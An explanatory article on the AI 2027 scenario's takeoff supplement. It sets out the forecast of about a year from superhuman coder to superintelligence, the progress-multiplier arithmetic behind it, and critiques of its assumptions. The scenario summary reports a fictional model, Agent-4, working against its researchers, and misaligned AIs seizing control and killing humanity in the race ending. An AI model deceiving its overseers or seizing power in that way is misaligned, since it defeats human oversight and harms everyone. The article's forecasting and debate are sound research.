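# The one-year takeoff forecast in AI 2027 and who would decide during it

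## What is the AI 2027 takeoff supplement?

The *Takeoff Forecast* is one of five research supplements to AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario of how artificial intelligence might overtake people at every kind of mental work and what companies and governments might do while that happens. The AI Futures Project, a small AI forecasting nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published the scenario online on April 3, 2025. The supplement estimates the time between the first AI that outperforms the best human coders and the first AI that far outperforms humans at every cognitive task. Forecasters call this period the takeoff, and the supplement's central estimate for it is about one year.

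### The authors and the supplements

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) has five authors. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, worked on governance at OpenAI until 2024 and in 2021 wrote a forecast of the years up to 2026. Eli Lifland is a forecaster who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting initiative. Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, and Romeo Dean specialises in AI chips. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us*, these four wrote the content and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it in a livelier style.

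The supplements cover computing power, timelines, takeoff, the goals AIs might acquire, and security. Alexander noticed that many readers had missed them, and in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* he credited them with turning a cool story into a contribution to a research debate. Lifland, who wrote the takeoff supplement with Kokotajlo, later described its role more modestly in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview about the scenario. He recalled that the team used its compute numbers directly in the story and took the AIs' goals from the goals supplement. He said the timelines and takeoff supplements came later and mainly explained reasoning the team already had. The takeoff work helped space the milestones relative to one another, but rewriting the plot for a takeoff twice as fast or twice as slow would have been a lot of work, and the team made few changes.

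The AI 2027 story is not the output of a model. Its takeoff lasts nine months, from March to December 2027, while the supplement's median is thirteen months. Kokotajlo and Lifland kept adjusting their numbers after they had fixed the story's dates. The two figures are close, but the same people produced both from much the same intuitions, so neither is an independent check on the other.

### OpenBrain and the two endings

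The leading company in the story is OpenBrain, which the team invented to avoid singling out a real one. Its rivals are three to nine months behind, and its successive models are named Agent-1 to Agent-5. In October 2027, after researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them, a joint committee of company leaders and government officials votes on whether to keep using it, and the story splits into two endings. In the race ending, OpenBrain presses on, AIs that do not share human goals gain control, and in 2030 they kill humanity with a bioweapon. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain switches to AIs whose reasoning people can monitor, and eventually builds a superintelligence that serves the committee. The team first wrote the race ending, which seemed most plausible to it, and the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* notes that the slowdown ending is not a recommendation. The team published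 its actual proposal later, in a separate scenario called *AI 2040: Plan A*.

### Four milestones

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) divides the takeoff into three steps between four milestones. Each milestone is a level of AI ability that the leading company reaches internally, whether or not it has released AI that capable to the public.

A **superhuman coder** (SC) does the coding work of AI research as well as the best human coder, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. Under the full definition, an AI company could use 5% of its computing power to run thirty times as many agents as it has human researchers, and each agent would finish coding tasks thirty times faster than the company's top coder. A researcher would still choose the experiment, but could then describe it to the AI, which would write the code, start the run and watch it for bugs. In AI 2027, Agent-3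 reaches this level in March 2027, when OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it that do the work of 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each sped up thirty times.

A **superhuman AI researcher** (SAR) can do the whole job of the best human AI researcher, with the same requirements for speed and number of copies. This includes research taste, or skill at choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. Someone could ask it for a model that learns from less data, and it would plan the research, carry it out and decide what to try next. In the story, the SAR is Agent-4. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of it at about fifty times human thinking speed, so they do roughly a year of work every week.

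A **superintelligent AI researcher** (SIAR) is vastly better at AI research than the best human. Kokotajlo and Lifland define "vastly" as twice the gap in ability between the company's median researcher and its best one, measured in multiples. If the best researcher's work were worth three times the median researcher's, the SIAR's would be worth nine times the best researcher's. As a loose illustration, they picture an AI that needs only a tenth of the experimental resources to make the same progress as an AI with the best human's research taste.

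An **artificial superintelligence** (ASI) meets the same standard in every cognitive task, not just AI research. In each field, its lead over the best human professional is twice that professional's lead over the median one. It could design a new training method, plan a military campaign or break into a defended computer network better than any specialist. In the story, ASI arrives in December 2027, a month after the SIAR.

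### Better software on the same chips

AI improves because companies use more compute (the computing power that goes into training and running models) and because they find better software (the algorithms and data that turn compute into ability). The AI Futures Project attributes about half of current progress to each. A company has made software progress if it matches last year's model with half the compute, or if it uses the same amount of compute to build a model that can do things last year's could not.

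A software-driven intelligence explosion is a vast improvement in AI over months or a few years that comes mainly from better software. An AI that is good at AI research finds a better way to train models. Its developer uses the method on chips it already owns to train an AI that is even better at research, which finds the next improvement sooner. But improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out, and a fixed stock of chips can run only so many experiments at once. Whether the process speeds up or gradually stops depends on whether the gains in research ability outweigh these limits, and most of the disagreement about the one-year figure stems from this question.

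Kokotajlo and Lifland focus on software because a company can use a new algorithm almost immediately, whereas a better chip design takes a long time to reach mass production. They therefore assume no growth in training compute during the takeoff. Lifland told AXRP that the company in this model also gets no additional computing power for experiments, and instead uses its existing chips better. OpenBrain still has a large stock, equivalent to about 10 million H100s (Nvidia AI chips) in 2027, according to the team's compute forecast.

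On its own, this assumption makes the estimated takeoff slower. A real company would keep buying chips, as OpenBrain does in the story, and Kokotajlo and Lifland think some hardware growth would make a fast takeoff more likely.

### When it starts and how long it lasts

The AI 2027 team separately forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive and how long AI would then take to surpass humans at everything. Readers who know AI 2027 only from the news have probably seen the two estimates combined into a single date. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times column, quotes Kokotajlo predicting AIs "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so".

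The timelines supplement, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), estimates when a superhuman coder will arrive. It gives each forecaster's median, the date he thinks is equally likely to prove too early or too late. After allowing for factors outside their models, Lifland's median was 2030 and Nikola Jurkovic's was 2028. Three professional forecasters from FutureSearch, whom the team had asked for independent numbers, had a group median of 2033. None of these medians is 2027, though all the forecasters saw 2027 as one of the most likely single years. Kokotajlo's own median for the intelligence explosion slipped from 2027 to 2028 while the team was still writing. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", and the authors have revised their dates more than once since then.

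A person can accept either the 2027 date or the one-year takeoff without accepting the other. They might expect superhuman coders in 2040 and superintelligence in 2041, or superhuman coders next spring and superintelligence a generation later.

Subtracting one median date from another does not give the median length of the takeoff. In forecasts that Lifland described to AXRP, his median date for an AI that beats top experts at nearly all cognitive work was three years after his median date for full coding automation, but his median for the interval itself was only about 1.25 years. The two figures differ because both stages could run very long. When two distributions skewed toward long durations are added together, the median of the total is higher than the sum of the two medians.

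### A conditional forecast

In the takeoff supplement, Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that a superhuman coder exists in March 2027, the date in the AI 2027 scenario, and estimate how long it would then take to develop superintelligence.

The choice of date affects the answer because Lifland thinks that early coders and fast takeoffs go together. If coding is fully automated soon, that will have taken relatively little computing power and relatively few new ideas, so the remaining distance is probably short too. The supplement makes a similar argument: most obstacles that could delay an AI researcher in 2027 would have delayed the coder too. By this reasoning, "about a year" applies if the coder arrives early, and we should expect a slower takeoff if it arrives in 2035.

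The inference is weaker if coding and research face different obstacles, and they may. A programmer can usually run a test to see whether code works, but nobody has a quick test for whether a research idea was good. Kokotajlo and Lifland allow that this difference might be "deep and large". If it is, the early arrival of an AI coder is little guide to how soon an AI researcher will follow.

Given both conditions, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate a median of about one year from superhuman coder to superintelligence, which puts superintelligence in April 2028. Their 80% interval runs from June 2027, three months after the superhuman coder, to some time after 2100.

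An 80% interval leaves 10% on each side, so they give about a 10% chance to a takeoff of three months or less, and about 10% to one that lasts beyond this century if nobody adds training compute. At one point they write that AI will "most likely" go from superhuman coders to superintelligence within a year, which slightly overstates their forecast, since their median is thirteen months. In its list of the supplements, the AI Futures Project claims only that a year is plausible. In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment because there is too little evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

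### Who could act within a year

The takeoff supplement covers how fast AI improves, and the scenario adds a view about who would make the key decisions. In its *Summary*, the AI Futures Project expects the public to lag months behind the best internal systems, so a small group of company leaders and government officials would make pivotal decisions with little oversight. In his launch post, Alexander writes that if the AI obeys its makers, power would by default concentrate in a "double-digit number" of technology magnates and members of the US executive branch.

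The team has also run more than thirty rounds of a four-hour tabletop exercise about this period, a role-playing game for eight to fourteen people. Past players include researchers from the leading AI companies, congressional staffers and journalists. The game opens in April 2027, just after a US company has built a superhuman coder, because the team regards this as the last moment in its scenario that feels anywhere close to a robust prediction. The team expects major governments to consider extreme moves from then on. The outcomes vary. In some sessions, governments aren't paying attention and power passes to the leading company. In others, China invades Taiwan, and a few have escalated to world war. A game cannot show how real officials would behave, but the range of outcomes suggests that the speed of the takeoff leaves much undecided about who ends up in charge.

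The leaders of the AI company are the first candidates to act during a one-year takeoff, since they run the project. The President and federal agencies, especially those concerned with defence and intelligence, could direct or restrain it. Congress could legislate or investigate, and courts could rule on whether the company or the government had broken the law. Outside the United States, the candidates include international bodies and foreign governments, both allies such as Britain and rivals such as China. A one-year takeoff might leave some of these with no time to act. Secrecy or a lack of legal power could also keep an institution out, even if the takeoff lasted ten years.

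## How does it get from superhuman coders to superintelligence in about a year?

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long human researchers would take to get from superhuman coders to superintelligence without AI help, then adjust for how much AI would speed up the work. Their median estimates without AI are 4 years from superhuman coder (SC) to superhuman AI researcher (SAR), 19 years from SAR to superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), and 95 years from SIAR to artificial superintelligence (ASI). They estimate that AI would make the work 5 times faster with an SC, rising to 2,000 times faster with ASI. At those speeds, the total of 118 years of research would take about ten months, and allowing for uncertainty raises the median to thirteen months.

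The inputs are harder to check than the division, which anyone can do by hand. Most of the inputs are the two authors' guesses, and the others are based on surveys with between five and 185 respondents.

### Human-only time and the progress multiplier

The human-only time from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher is the number of years OpenBrain's researchers would take to build the second if they had just built the first but couldn't use it. In this thought experiment, the company can't hire more researchers, buy more chips, or train a model with more computing power than it used for the superhuman coder. The researchers can run experiments on AIs, but AIs can't suggest the experiments or write the code for them.

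The progress multiplier is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than without it. If a company using AI gets as much done in one week as it would have in five weeks without AI, the multiplier is 5. Both versions of the company have the same chips, so the multiplier accounts for time spent waiting on experiments. Both also have the staff OpenBrain would have had if nobody had automated research. Otherwise a company could raise its multiplier by firing people, since the version without AI would slow down while the AI stayed the same.

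The multiplier does not allow for discoveries getting harder over time. Lifland told AXRP that it doesn't need to, because it compares humans and AIs at the same stage of research, with the same problems left to solve. If those problems are hard, humans working without AI will take longer to solve them.

The milestone definitions fix how much labour the AIs supply. With 30 times as many agents as human researchers, each working 30 times faster than the best coder, a superhuman coder (SC) supplies 900 times the labour before counting any difference in skill. Speed here means how quickly the agents finish tasks, not how fast they think. Kokotajlo and Lifland limit the SC to 5% of the company's computing power because they expect companies to spend about that share on automated research by then.

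Superhuman AI researchers (SARs) and superintelligent AI researchers (SIARs) have to be as fast and as numerous as superhuman coders. An SIAR's lead over an SAR, measured in doublings of the value of their work, is twice the SAR's lead over the company's median researcher.

### Doing the calculation by hand

The table shows the inputs, the result of a hand calculation, and the median from Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation.

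| Step | Human-only time: median (80% interval) | Multiplier at start | Multiplier at end | By hand | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 15% chance of zero, otherwise 4 years (1.5 to 10) | 5 | 25 | 0.40 years | 0.3 years |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25 | 250 | 0.30 years | 0.3 years |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 | 2,000 | 0.16 years | 0.16 years |

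Lifland gave AXRP a quick version of the calculation from memory. If a step would take humans three years and AI makes the work five times faster, it takes three fifths of a year. In the simulation, the multiplier instead rises exponentially from 5 at SC to 25 at SAR as the work gets done, so it is about 11 at the halfway point.

If T is the human-only time, and a and b are the multipliers at the start and end of a step, the calendar time is:

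t = T(1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a)

This formula is a reconstruction. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe the exponential rise in words and leave the sums to their code.

The step from SC to SAR takes 4 × 0.16 / 1.61, or 0.40 years (just under five months), where 0.16 is 1/5 − 1/25 and 1.61 is the natural logarithm of 25/5. With a constant multiplier of 5, it would take 0.8 years, so the multiplier's rise during the step halves the time. The step from SAR to SIAR takes 19 × 0.036 / 2.30, or 0.30 years. The step from SIAR to ASI would take humans the longest, but it takes AIs the least time, at 95 × 0.0035 / 2.08, or 0.16 years (about two months).

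The simulation's median for SC to SAR is 0.3 years rather than 0.40 because there is a 15% chance that the first SC is already an SAR. If 100 simulated takeoffs are sorted by how long this step takes, the first 15 take no time, so the median falls at about the 35th of the remaining 85. The human-only time there is about 3.4 years, and the formula gives 0.34 years. The formula also comes within a few hundredths of a year of the simulation's 90th percentile for this step, 0.95 years, which suggests that the reconstruction is right.

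Kokotajlo and Lifland give an 80% interval of 0.04 to 56 years for the step from SAR to SIAR, but the 56 looks like a misprint for 5.6. Their 380 human-only years works out to about six calendar years, and their interval for the SIAR's arrival date ends in 2034.

The three simulated medians add up to about nine months, but the median for the whole takeoff is thirteen. As with Lifland's dates, medians don't add when any stage could run very long. Suppose each of three independent steps had a 70% chance of taking three months and a 30% chance of taking five years. Each step's median would be three months, but the chance of all three being quick would be only 34%, so the median for the whole would be more than five years. The effect in the actual forecast is much smaller, partly because Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that the steps tend to be fast or slow together.

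All the uncertainty in the simulation comes from human-only time. Kokotajlo and Lifland didn't have time to model uncertainty about the multipliers, so every simulated takeoff uses multipliers of 5, 25, 250 and 2,000. But one of their methods for estimating the SAR's multiplier gives a 90% range of 8 to 139. If the SIAR's multiplier were still ten times the SAR's, the step from SAR to SIAR would take about eleven months at the low end of that range and three weeks at the high end.

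### How long humans would take

Lifland told AXRP that human-only time was probably the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard to know how to ask anyone about it. Kokotajlo supplied some of the estimates, and Lifland extrapolated from them to the later milestones. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has since replaced the method with a single model of timelines and takeoff.

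To estimate the time from SC to SAR, Kokotajlo and Lifland consider what the SC might lack. They give a 15% chance that it lacks nothing, because people are bad at guessing which skills will be hard for AIs, and whatever makes an AI a great coder may also make it a great researcher. They give a 25% chance that it only needs new training exercises, such as predicting the result of an experiment before running it. Humans would need about 2 years to design and test these.

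There is another 30% chance that the training would also take far more computing power than training the SC did, perhaps because teams of AIs would have to practise on large research projects. The company can't buy more chips in this thought experiment, so its researchers would first have to make training more efficient, which might take 5 years. In the remaining 30% of cases, the SC needs something nobody has invented yet, such as a way to learn from much less data. The estimate for that is also about 5 years, with an upper end of 15, because AI researchers have overcome many similar barriers in the past decade. Combining the cases gives the 15% chance of zero years and the median of 4 years otherwise.

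The AI 2027 takeoff forecast uses a formula for diminishing returns to estimate the effort needed to get from SAR to SIAR. It measures effort in years of research at the 2025 pace, and estimates that it will take about 10 of these for AI to match OpenBrain's median researcher. Getting from there to an SAR takes another 5, which multiplies the total by 1.5. The forecast assumes that each equal gain in skill multiplies the total by the same amount. An SIAR is by definition two such gains beyond an SAR, so the total rises to 15 × 1.5² = 33.75 years. Subtracting the first 15 leaves about 19 years of research between SAR and SIAR.

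The answer is very sensitive to the 5 years from median researcher to SAR, for which the 80% interval is 1 to 25. Putting 1 into the formula gives 2.3 years and 25 gives nearly 400, which is roughly the interval in the table. If humans needed 10 years instead of 5 to get from the median researcher to an SAR, they would need 60 more to reach an SIAR.

The same figures can be used to calculate the returns parameter, r, which is the number of times AI research labour doubles in value for each doubling of cumulative effort. Going from 10 years of effort to 15 is about 0.6 of a doubling. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate, drawing on a small survey, that this makes research about five times faster, which is 2.3 doublings. Dividing 2.3 by 0.6 gives an r of about 4, so one doubling of effort would make the AIs' labour sixteen times as valuable. Any r above 1 means improvements come faster and faster.

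An r of 4 is higher than other modellers' estimates, but the simulation doesn't use it directly, and the multipliers imply lower values. Between SAR and SIAR, total effort grows by a factor of 2.25 while the multiplier grows by a factor of 10, which corresponds to an r of about 2.8. Between SIAR and ASI, the implied r is about 1.7. This decline fits AI 2027's prediction that r will fall as AI approaches the limits of intelligence.

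AI 2027 reuses the formula for the step from SIAR to ASI, with a guess that the gap in skill is about one and a half times the gap between SAR and SIAR. Most of the gap comes from having to outclass the best people in the whole field rather than in one company. The rest comes from extending the lead from AI research to every other cognitive task, which AI 2027 expects to be fairly easy because many research skills would transfer. With every input at its median, the formula gives 33.75 × 2.25^1.5 − 33.75, or about 80 years. The simulation, which draws the inputs at random, has a median of 95 years.

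The 80% interval for this step extends to a million years. Kokotajlo and Lifland think that is probably too high, but they can imagine software progress slowing to almost nothing if a company never got more training compute. Human-only time also may not make sense this far ahead. Superintelligent AIs might make discoveries that humans never would on their own, just as humans have made discoveries that chimpanzees never could. The human-only time and the multiplier would then both be infinite. Kokotajlo and Lifland say they aren't sure how to handle this.

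### How much an AI coder would speed up research

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that a superhuman coder would speed up coding about a hundredfold. It would speed up research much less, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run, discuss the results and decide what to try next. To estimate the overall effect, they ask what a company could do differently if writing code took almost no time.

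The largest gain on Kokotajlo and Lifland's list comes from concentrating chips on the most important project. Suppose a company's best team uses 20% of the company's chips. Today, giving that team all of them might make it only 1.5 times faster, because many would sit idle while the team wrote code. With a superhuman coder writing the code, the team could start its next experiment almost as soon as the last one finished, and might go five times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland think concentrating chips this way would speed up research across the company by 1.5 to 3 times.

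AI 2027 then multiplies by several smaller factors. Running smaller experiments where possible and wasting less computing power on bugs and failed runs each contribute a factor of 1.2 to 2. More elaborate experiments, which test several things at once, contribute 1.1 to 1.5. Copies of the same AI would share blind spots, so there is also a factor of 0.8 to 1. The result is 5.8, with a 90% range of 3.4 to 10, and AI 2027 settles on 5.

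### Three estimates for an AI researcher

AI 2027 uses three methods to estimate the multiplier for the superhuman AI researcher (SAR). The first extends the list of factors, adding large gains for better research taste, and gives 417. AI 2027 gives this result little weight because it "feels too high". The other two methods rely more on surveys and give 26 and 24, so AI 2027 uses 25.

The calculation behind the 26 starts from the assumption that everyone at OpenBrain works 30 times faster. Each researcher would then have only a thirtieth as much computing power per hour of thinking. In an informal Slack poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that they would work at 60% of their usual speed with a tenth of the computing power. (A Twitter poll with 185 responses asked about having ten times more, and the median answer was a speed-up of between 1.2 and 2 times.) Kokotajlo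 and Lifland lowered the 60% to 40% because researchers at the leading companies run bigger experiments, then extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth of the computing power. Working 30 times faster at 22% efficiency gives a multiplier of about 7.

Their arithmetic is slightly off here. The formula they give, 0.4 to the power of log 30 / log 10, comes to 26%, which would make the multiplier nearly 8. Lifland would also have raised the multiplier from 7 to about 10 because AIs don't sleep, while Kokotajlo preferred to leave it at 7. Lowering the poll's 60% to 40% matters more than either of these, and it makes the takeoff slower. Without that change, the multiplier at this stage would be about 14.

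They multiplied the 7 by 3 because there would also be 30 times as many workers, who could put more thought into each experiment and work on theory that needs few chips. They multiplied by another 2.5 because every SAR would be as good as the company's best researcher. They then roughly halved the result because the SARs would lack diversity.

The 2.5 comes from a survey of eight friends who worked, or used to work, at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked them how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best researcher rather than its median one. Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed 4 times faster, and the median answer was 6.25. Since a real company already has some of its best people, they counted only half of this gain, measured in doublings, which means taking the square root of 6.25 to get 2.5.

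The figure of 24 starts from five interviews in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). In March 2024, the interviewers asked current and former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that 30 AI copies, each working 30 times faster, had replaced every employee. The researchers' estimates of how much faster overall AI progress would be ranged from about 1.5 times (three years of progress in two) to about 20 times (60 years in three).

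Kokotajlo and Lifland took the average on a logarithmic scale, which was about 5. They doubled it because half of AI progress comes from computing power, which the copies wouldn't speed up in this scenario. They then multiplied the result by 2.5, again because every SAR would be as good as the best researcher.

They were surprised that the two survey methods gave such similar answers. But both use the 2.5 from the same eight friends, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Without the researcher who answered 20, the average falls to about 3.5, and the final multiplier falls from 24 to about 17. Forethought found the five through its own professional networks and thinks their views best represent researchers who expect fast progress.

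The interviews may also understate the multiplier. One researcher expected the next three years of progress to come ten times faster, but the next ten years to come only about three times faster. Answers like this probably allow for discoveries getting harder. The takeoff calculation already includes that difficulty in human-only time, so it may count it twice.

The discarded figure of 417 casts some doubt on the coder's multiplier of 5, because both came from multiplying a list of factors. Multiplying can overstate the total if the factors overlap. For example, a company that catches a bug before an experiment starts can't save the same chips again by stopping the experiment early. Similarly, when the five researchers interviewed estimated each factor separately, their answers multiplied to about 14 on average, nearly three times their direct estimates.

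If the SC's multiplier were too high by the same proportion, the correct value would be about 2, and getting from SC to SAR would take nine months instead of five. Kokotajlo and Lifland mention the implausible SAR result as a reason to lower their estimate for the SC. They also point out that the estimate leaves out any help an SC would give with choosing experiments, and that including this help would raise it.

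The interviewees disagreed most about how much a company would gain from allocating its people and chips better, which is close to the largest item in the coder's breakdown. One expected entire projects to go 5% faster, and another expected them to go 10 to 100 times faster. Views that far apart make it hard to either support or rule out a range of 1.5 to 3.

### Multipliers beyond the best humans

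Kokotajlo and Lifland extrapolated from differences among people to estimate the effect of an SIAR, because they could not survey researchers about how much they would achieve with one. Their eight friends also estimated the effect of research taste alone. The median answer was that research would go 3.25 times faster if everyone's taste were as good as the best researcher's rather than the median researcher's. An SIAR is two such gaps above an SAR, and 3.25² is about 10, so the multiplier rises from 25 to 250.

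This assumes that better taste keeps helping well beyond the human range. AI 2027 argues that it would, because the best researchers are far ahead of their colleagues and nothing suggests that they are close to a limit. If extra skill were adding less and less, we might expect the top researchers to be bunched together. The gap between researchers is a reason to expect some room for improvement beyond the best human, but it doesn't show how much. The guess in AI 2027 that AI could eventually choose experiments at least 1,000 times better than people do is much less certain than the differences among people it is based on.

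For ASI, the same reasoning would give a multiplier of about 4,400, which AI 2027 cuts to 2,000 to allow for diminishing returns. Using 4,400 would shorten the takeoff by only about two weeks, because by this point research is already going at least 250 times faster than humans could manage.

### What other forecasters thought

Kokotajlo and Lifland also asked four professional forecasters from FutureSearch for estimates, and the forecasters expected a slower takeoff. Their combined median for SC to SAR was 0.55 years, nearly twice Kokotajlo and Lifland's figure. For SAR to SIAR, three of them gave a combined median of 1 year, more than three times Kokotajlo and Lifland's figure, assuming that the SAR arrived in 2027. The two medians total about a year and a half, not counting the final step to ASI.

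Judging by their estimates, the forecasters disagreed with AI 2027 mainly about how much AI would speed up research. They expected humans working alone to need less time to get from SAR to SIAR, with a median of 11.5 years compared with 19 in AI 2027. If AIs do 11.5 years of research in one year, they are working about 12 times faster than humans. AI 2027's figures imply a speed-up of more than 60 times for the same step.

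The forecasters also gave less weight to a very long delay. The upper end of their range was 2.1 years for each of the two steps, while the interval in AI 2027 for the SIAR's arrival extends to seven years after the SC.

### The forecast and the story

The forecast and the race ending give similar dates until the last step.

| Milestone | Forecast: median (80% interval) | Race ending |
|---|---|---|
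| SC | March 2027 (assumed) | March 2027 |
| SAR | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | August 2027 |
| SIAR | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | November 2027 |
| ASI | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | December 2027 |

The story's nine-month takeoff matches the sum of the three simulated medians, so it shows roughly what would happen if every step took its median time. By the authors' estimates, the median for the whole takeoff is four months longer, because at least one step is often badly delayed. The match between the story and the summed medians is partly luck, since the authors had already fixed the story's dates, but they write that they find those dates nearly as plausible as their medians.

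The story's multipliers also differ slightly from the forecast's. In the version the AI Futures Project published, Agent-3 makes algorithmic progress 4 times faster in March 2027, rather than 5. The lower multiplier would add about three weeks to the step from SC to SAR. Because software accounts for only about half of AI progress, the team estimates that AI progress overall is roughly 2 times faster.

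By September 2027 in the story, Agent-4 is speeding up algorithmic progress about 50 times, twice the forecast's figure of 25 for an SAR. The two figures are compatible because 25 is the multiplier only when the SAR first arrives, which in the story is August. By the reconstructed formula, the multiplier would take about two months to double from there.

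## What could stretch the year into many years?

AI 2027 estimates the length of the takeoff by dividing the time humans alone would need by a progress multiplier. The takeoff can therefore take longer than forecast only if there is more work to do or AI speeds it up less. Some well-known objections would add months, while a less well-known guess about how quickly research gets harder could add decades.

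### The steps that stay slow

Under Amdahl's law, a principle from computer engineering, the part of a job that doesn't speed up limits how much faster the whole job can get. Suppose a team spends 80 days of a 100-day experiment writing and fixing code, and the other 20 waiting for results and deciding what to try next. If AI makes the coding a hundred times faster, the 80 days shrink to 0.8 but the 20 remain, so the experiment takes 20.8 days and research speeds up less than fivefold. Even instant coding would make it only five times faster. In general, if a share p of the work goes s times faster, the whole job goes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times faster.

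*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a blog post from soon after the scenario came out, applies this to the forecast's much larger multipliers. In the comments, its author imagines 200 activities that each make up at least 0.1% of AI research. AI is vastly better than people at 150 of them and moderately better at 40, but gives no real help with the other ten, which might include cleaning data, designing evaluations and safety testing. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so research can never go more than 100 times faster, while the forecast needs it to go 250 and then 2,000 times faster.

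Kokotajlo and Lifland had already answered a simpler version of this. Amdahl's law assumes the team does the same tasks as before, but an AI with better research taste would choose different experiments. If each experiment in the example taught the team three times as much, progress would be about 14 times faster than at the start, even though the 20 slow days would take just as long.

The post's author replied that few activities work like this, since well-chosen experiments don't make up for bad data. *When Decades Become Days*, a later essay by the same author, describes how much better AI would have to be to speed up research 2,500-fold. The AI might choose experiments ten times better, learn five times more from each, avoid the bugs that waste half of them, and run each with a twenty-fifth of the computing power. The essay calls any one of these a remarkable achievement.

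Ryan Greenblatt, a commenter on the first post, made a stronger reply. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) can by definition do the whole job of the best human researcher, thirty times faster. Even if it were no better than people at the ten stubborn activities, it would finish them thirty times faster, which raises the ceiling from 100 to 3,000. If AI were useless at one of them, the company wouldn't have built an SAR yet. Only steps that a faster worker can't speed up, such as a training run, would still limit the pace of research. The post's author agreed that the original argument had rested mainly on a misunderstanding of the milestones.

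Greenblatt's reply succeeds, but it requires a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) with no serious weaknesses, which is harder to build than the name suggests. Greenblatt thinks it would probably have to compete with the best human experts at basically everything except vision. The post's author thinks that humans working alone would need more than the forecast's 1.5 to 10 years to get from a superhuman coder (SC) to an SAR. If they needed 20, the hand formula would put the SAR two years after the SC instead of five months. That would more than double the length of the one-year takeoff, but it wouldn't stretch it to 20 years.

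Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, tried to measure whether AI is taking over research work fast enough for AI progress to keep accelerating. The model assumes that people always do some share of AI research, and that progress can keep accelerating only if this share shrinks quickly. Nobody has published a full list of research tasks, so Tadepalli used the length of software and research tasks that AI can complete, as measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. By the central estimate, each time that length doubles, AI takes over about 60% of the work people still do. Counting only the gains from better software, Tadepalli found that the human share shrinks fast enough in 85% of simulations.

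That is encouraging for the forecast, but the calculation treats length as the only thing that makes a task hard for AI. If AI can't learn some short but essential task, such as judging whether an idea is worth pursuing, the human share could stop shrinking long before it neared zero.

Amdahl's law applies more strongly to the last step, from an AI that excels at AI research to one that excels at everything. *When Decades Become Days* compares this step to the work of Waymo, the self-driving car company, which has spent years improving its software by watching how its cars behave on real streets. When Waymo rented a San Francisco parking lot for idle cars, the cars unexpectedly began honking at one another in the middle of the night. An AI may likewise need to run real businesses before it is much better than people at business strategy, and doing research faster can't shorten the time it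 takes to see how a business performs over a year.

The forecast assumes that research skills will mostly transfer to other fields. One author argued in the comments on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* that an AI able to learn from very little data would quickly pick up whatever else it needed to know. The same author conceded that the supplement didn't justify this thoroughly, because the team "didn't get around to it". This is the authors' weakest reply. If they are wrong, the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) could still arrive on schedule, but artificial superintelligence (ASI) could follow years later.

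### Faster researchers on the same chips

Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that a shortage of chips will hold research back, so they estimate that making every researcher thirty times faster would speed up research only sevenfold. Critics think the shortage will slow research more than that. They expect that, past some point, extra thinking would add almost nothing because the researchers would just be waiting for results.

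Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, researchers can keep making up for missing experiments with more careful thought. If it is below 1, a fixed stock of chips caps research effort, however many capable AIs the company runs.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated the elasticity from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period. The more computing per employee a company buys in response, the more easily computing and researchers must substitute for each other. This approach gave an elasticity of 2.58, which would be high enough to allow a software-driven intelligence explosion.

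Whitfill and Wu's second version changes one assumption. Useful experiments may need to grow as AI models do, so this version counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. The theory rules out negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that thought can't replace experiments at all. An explosion would then require each discovery to make later ones so much easier that human researchers could set it off without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

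The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. The companies don't publish how much computing they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of what they used for training. In the second version, this means assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that the resulting estimate could be badly wrong. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and suggest that AI companies give teams random amounts of labour and computing power and compare the results.

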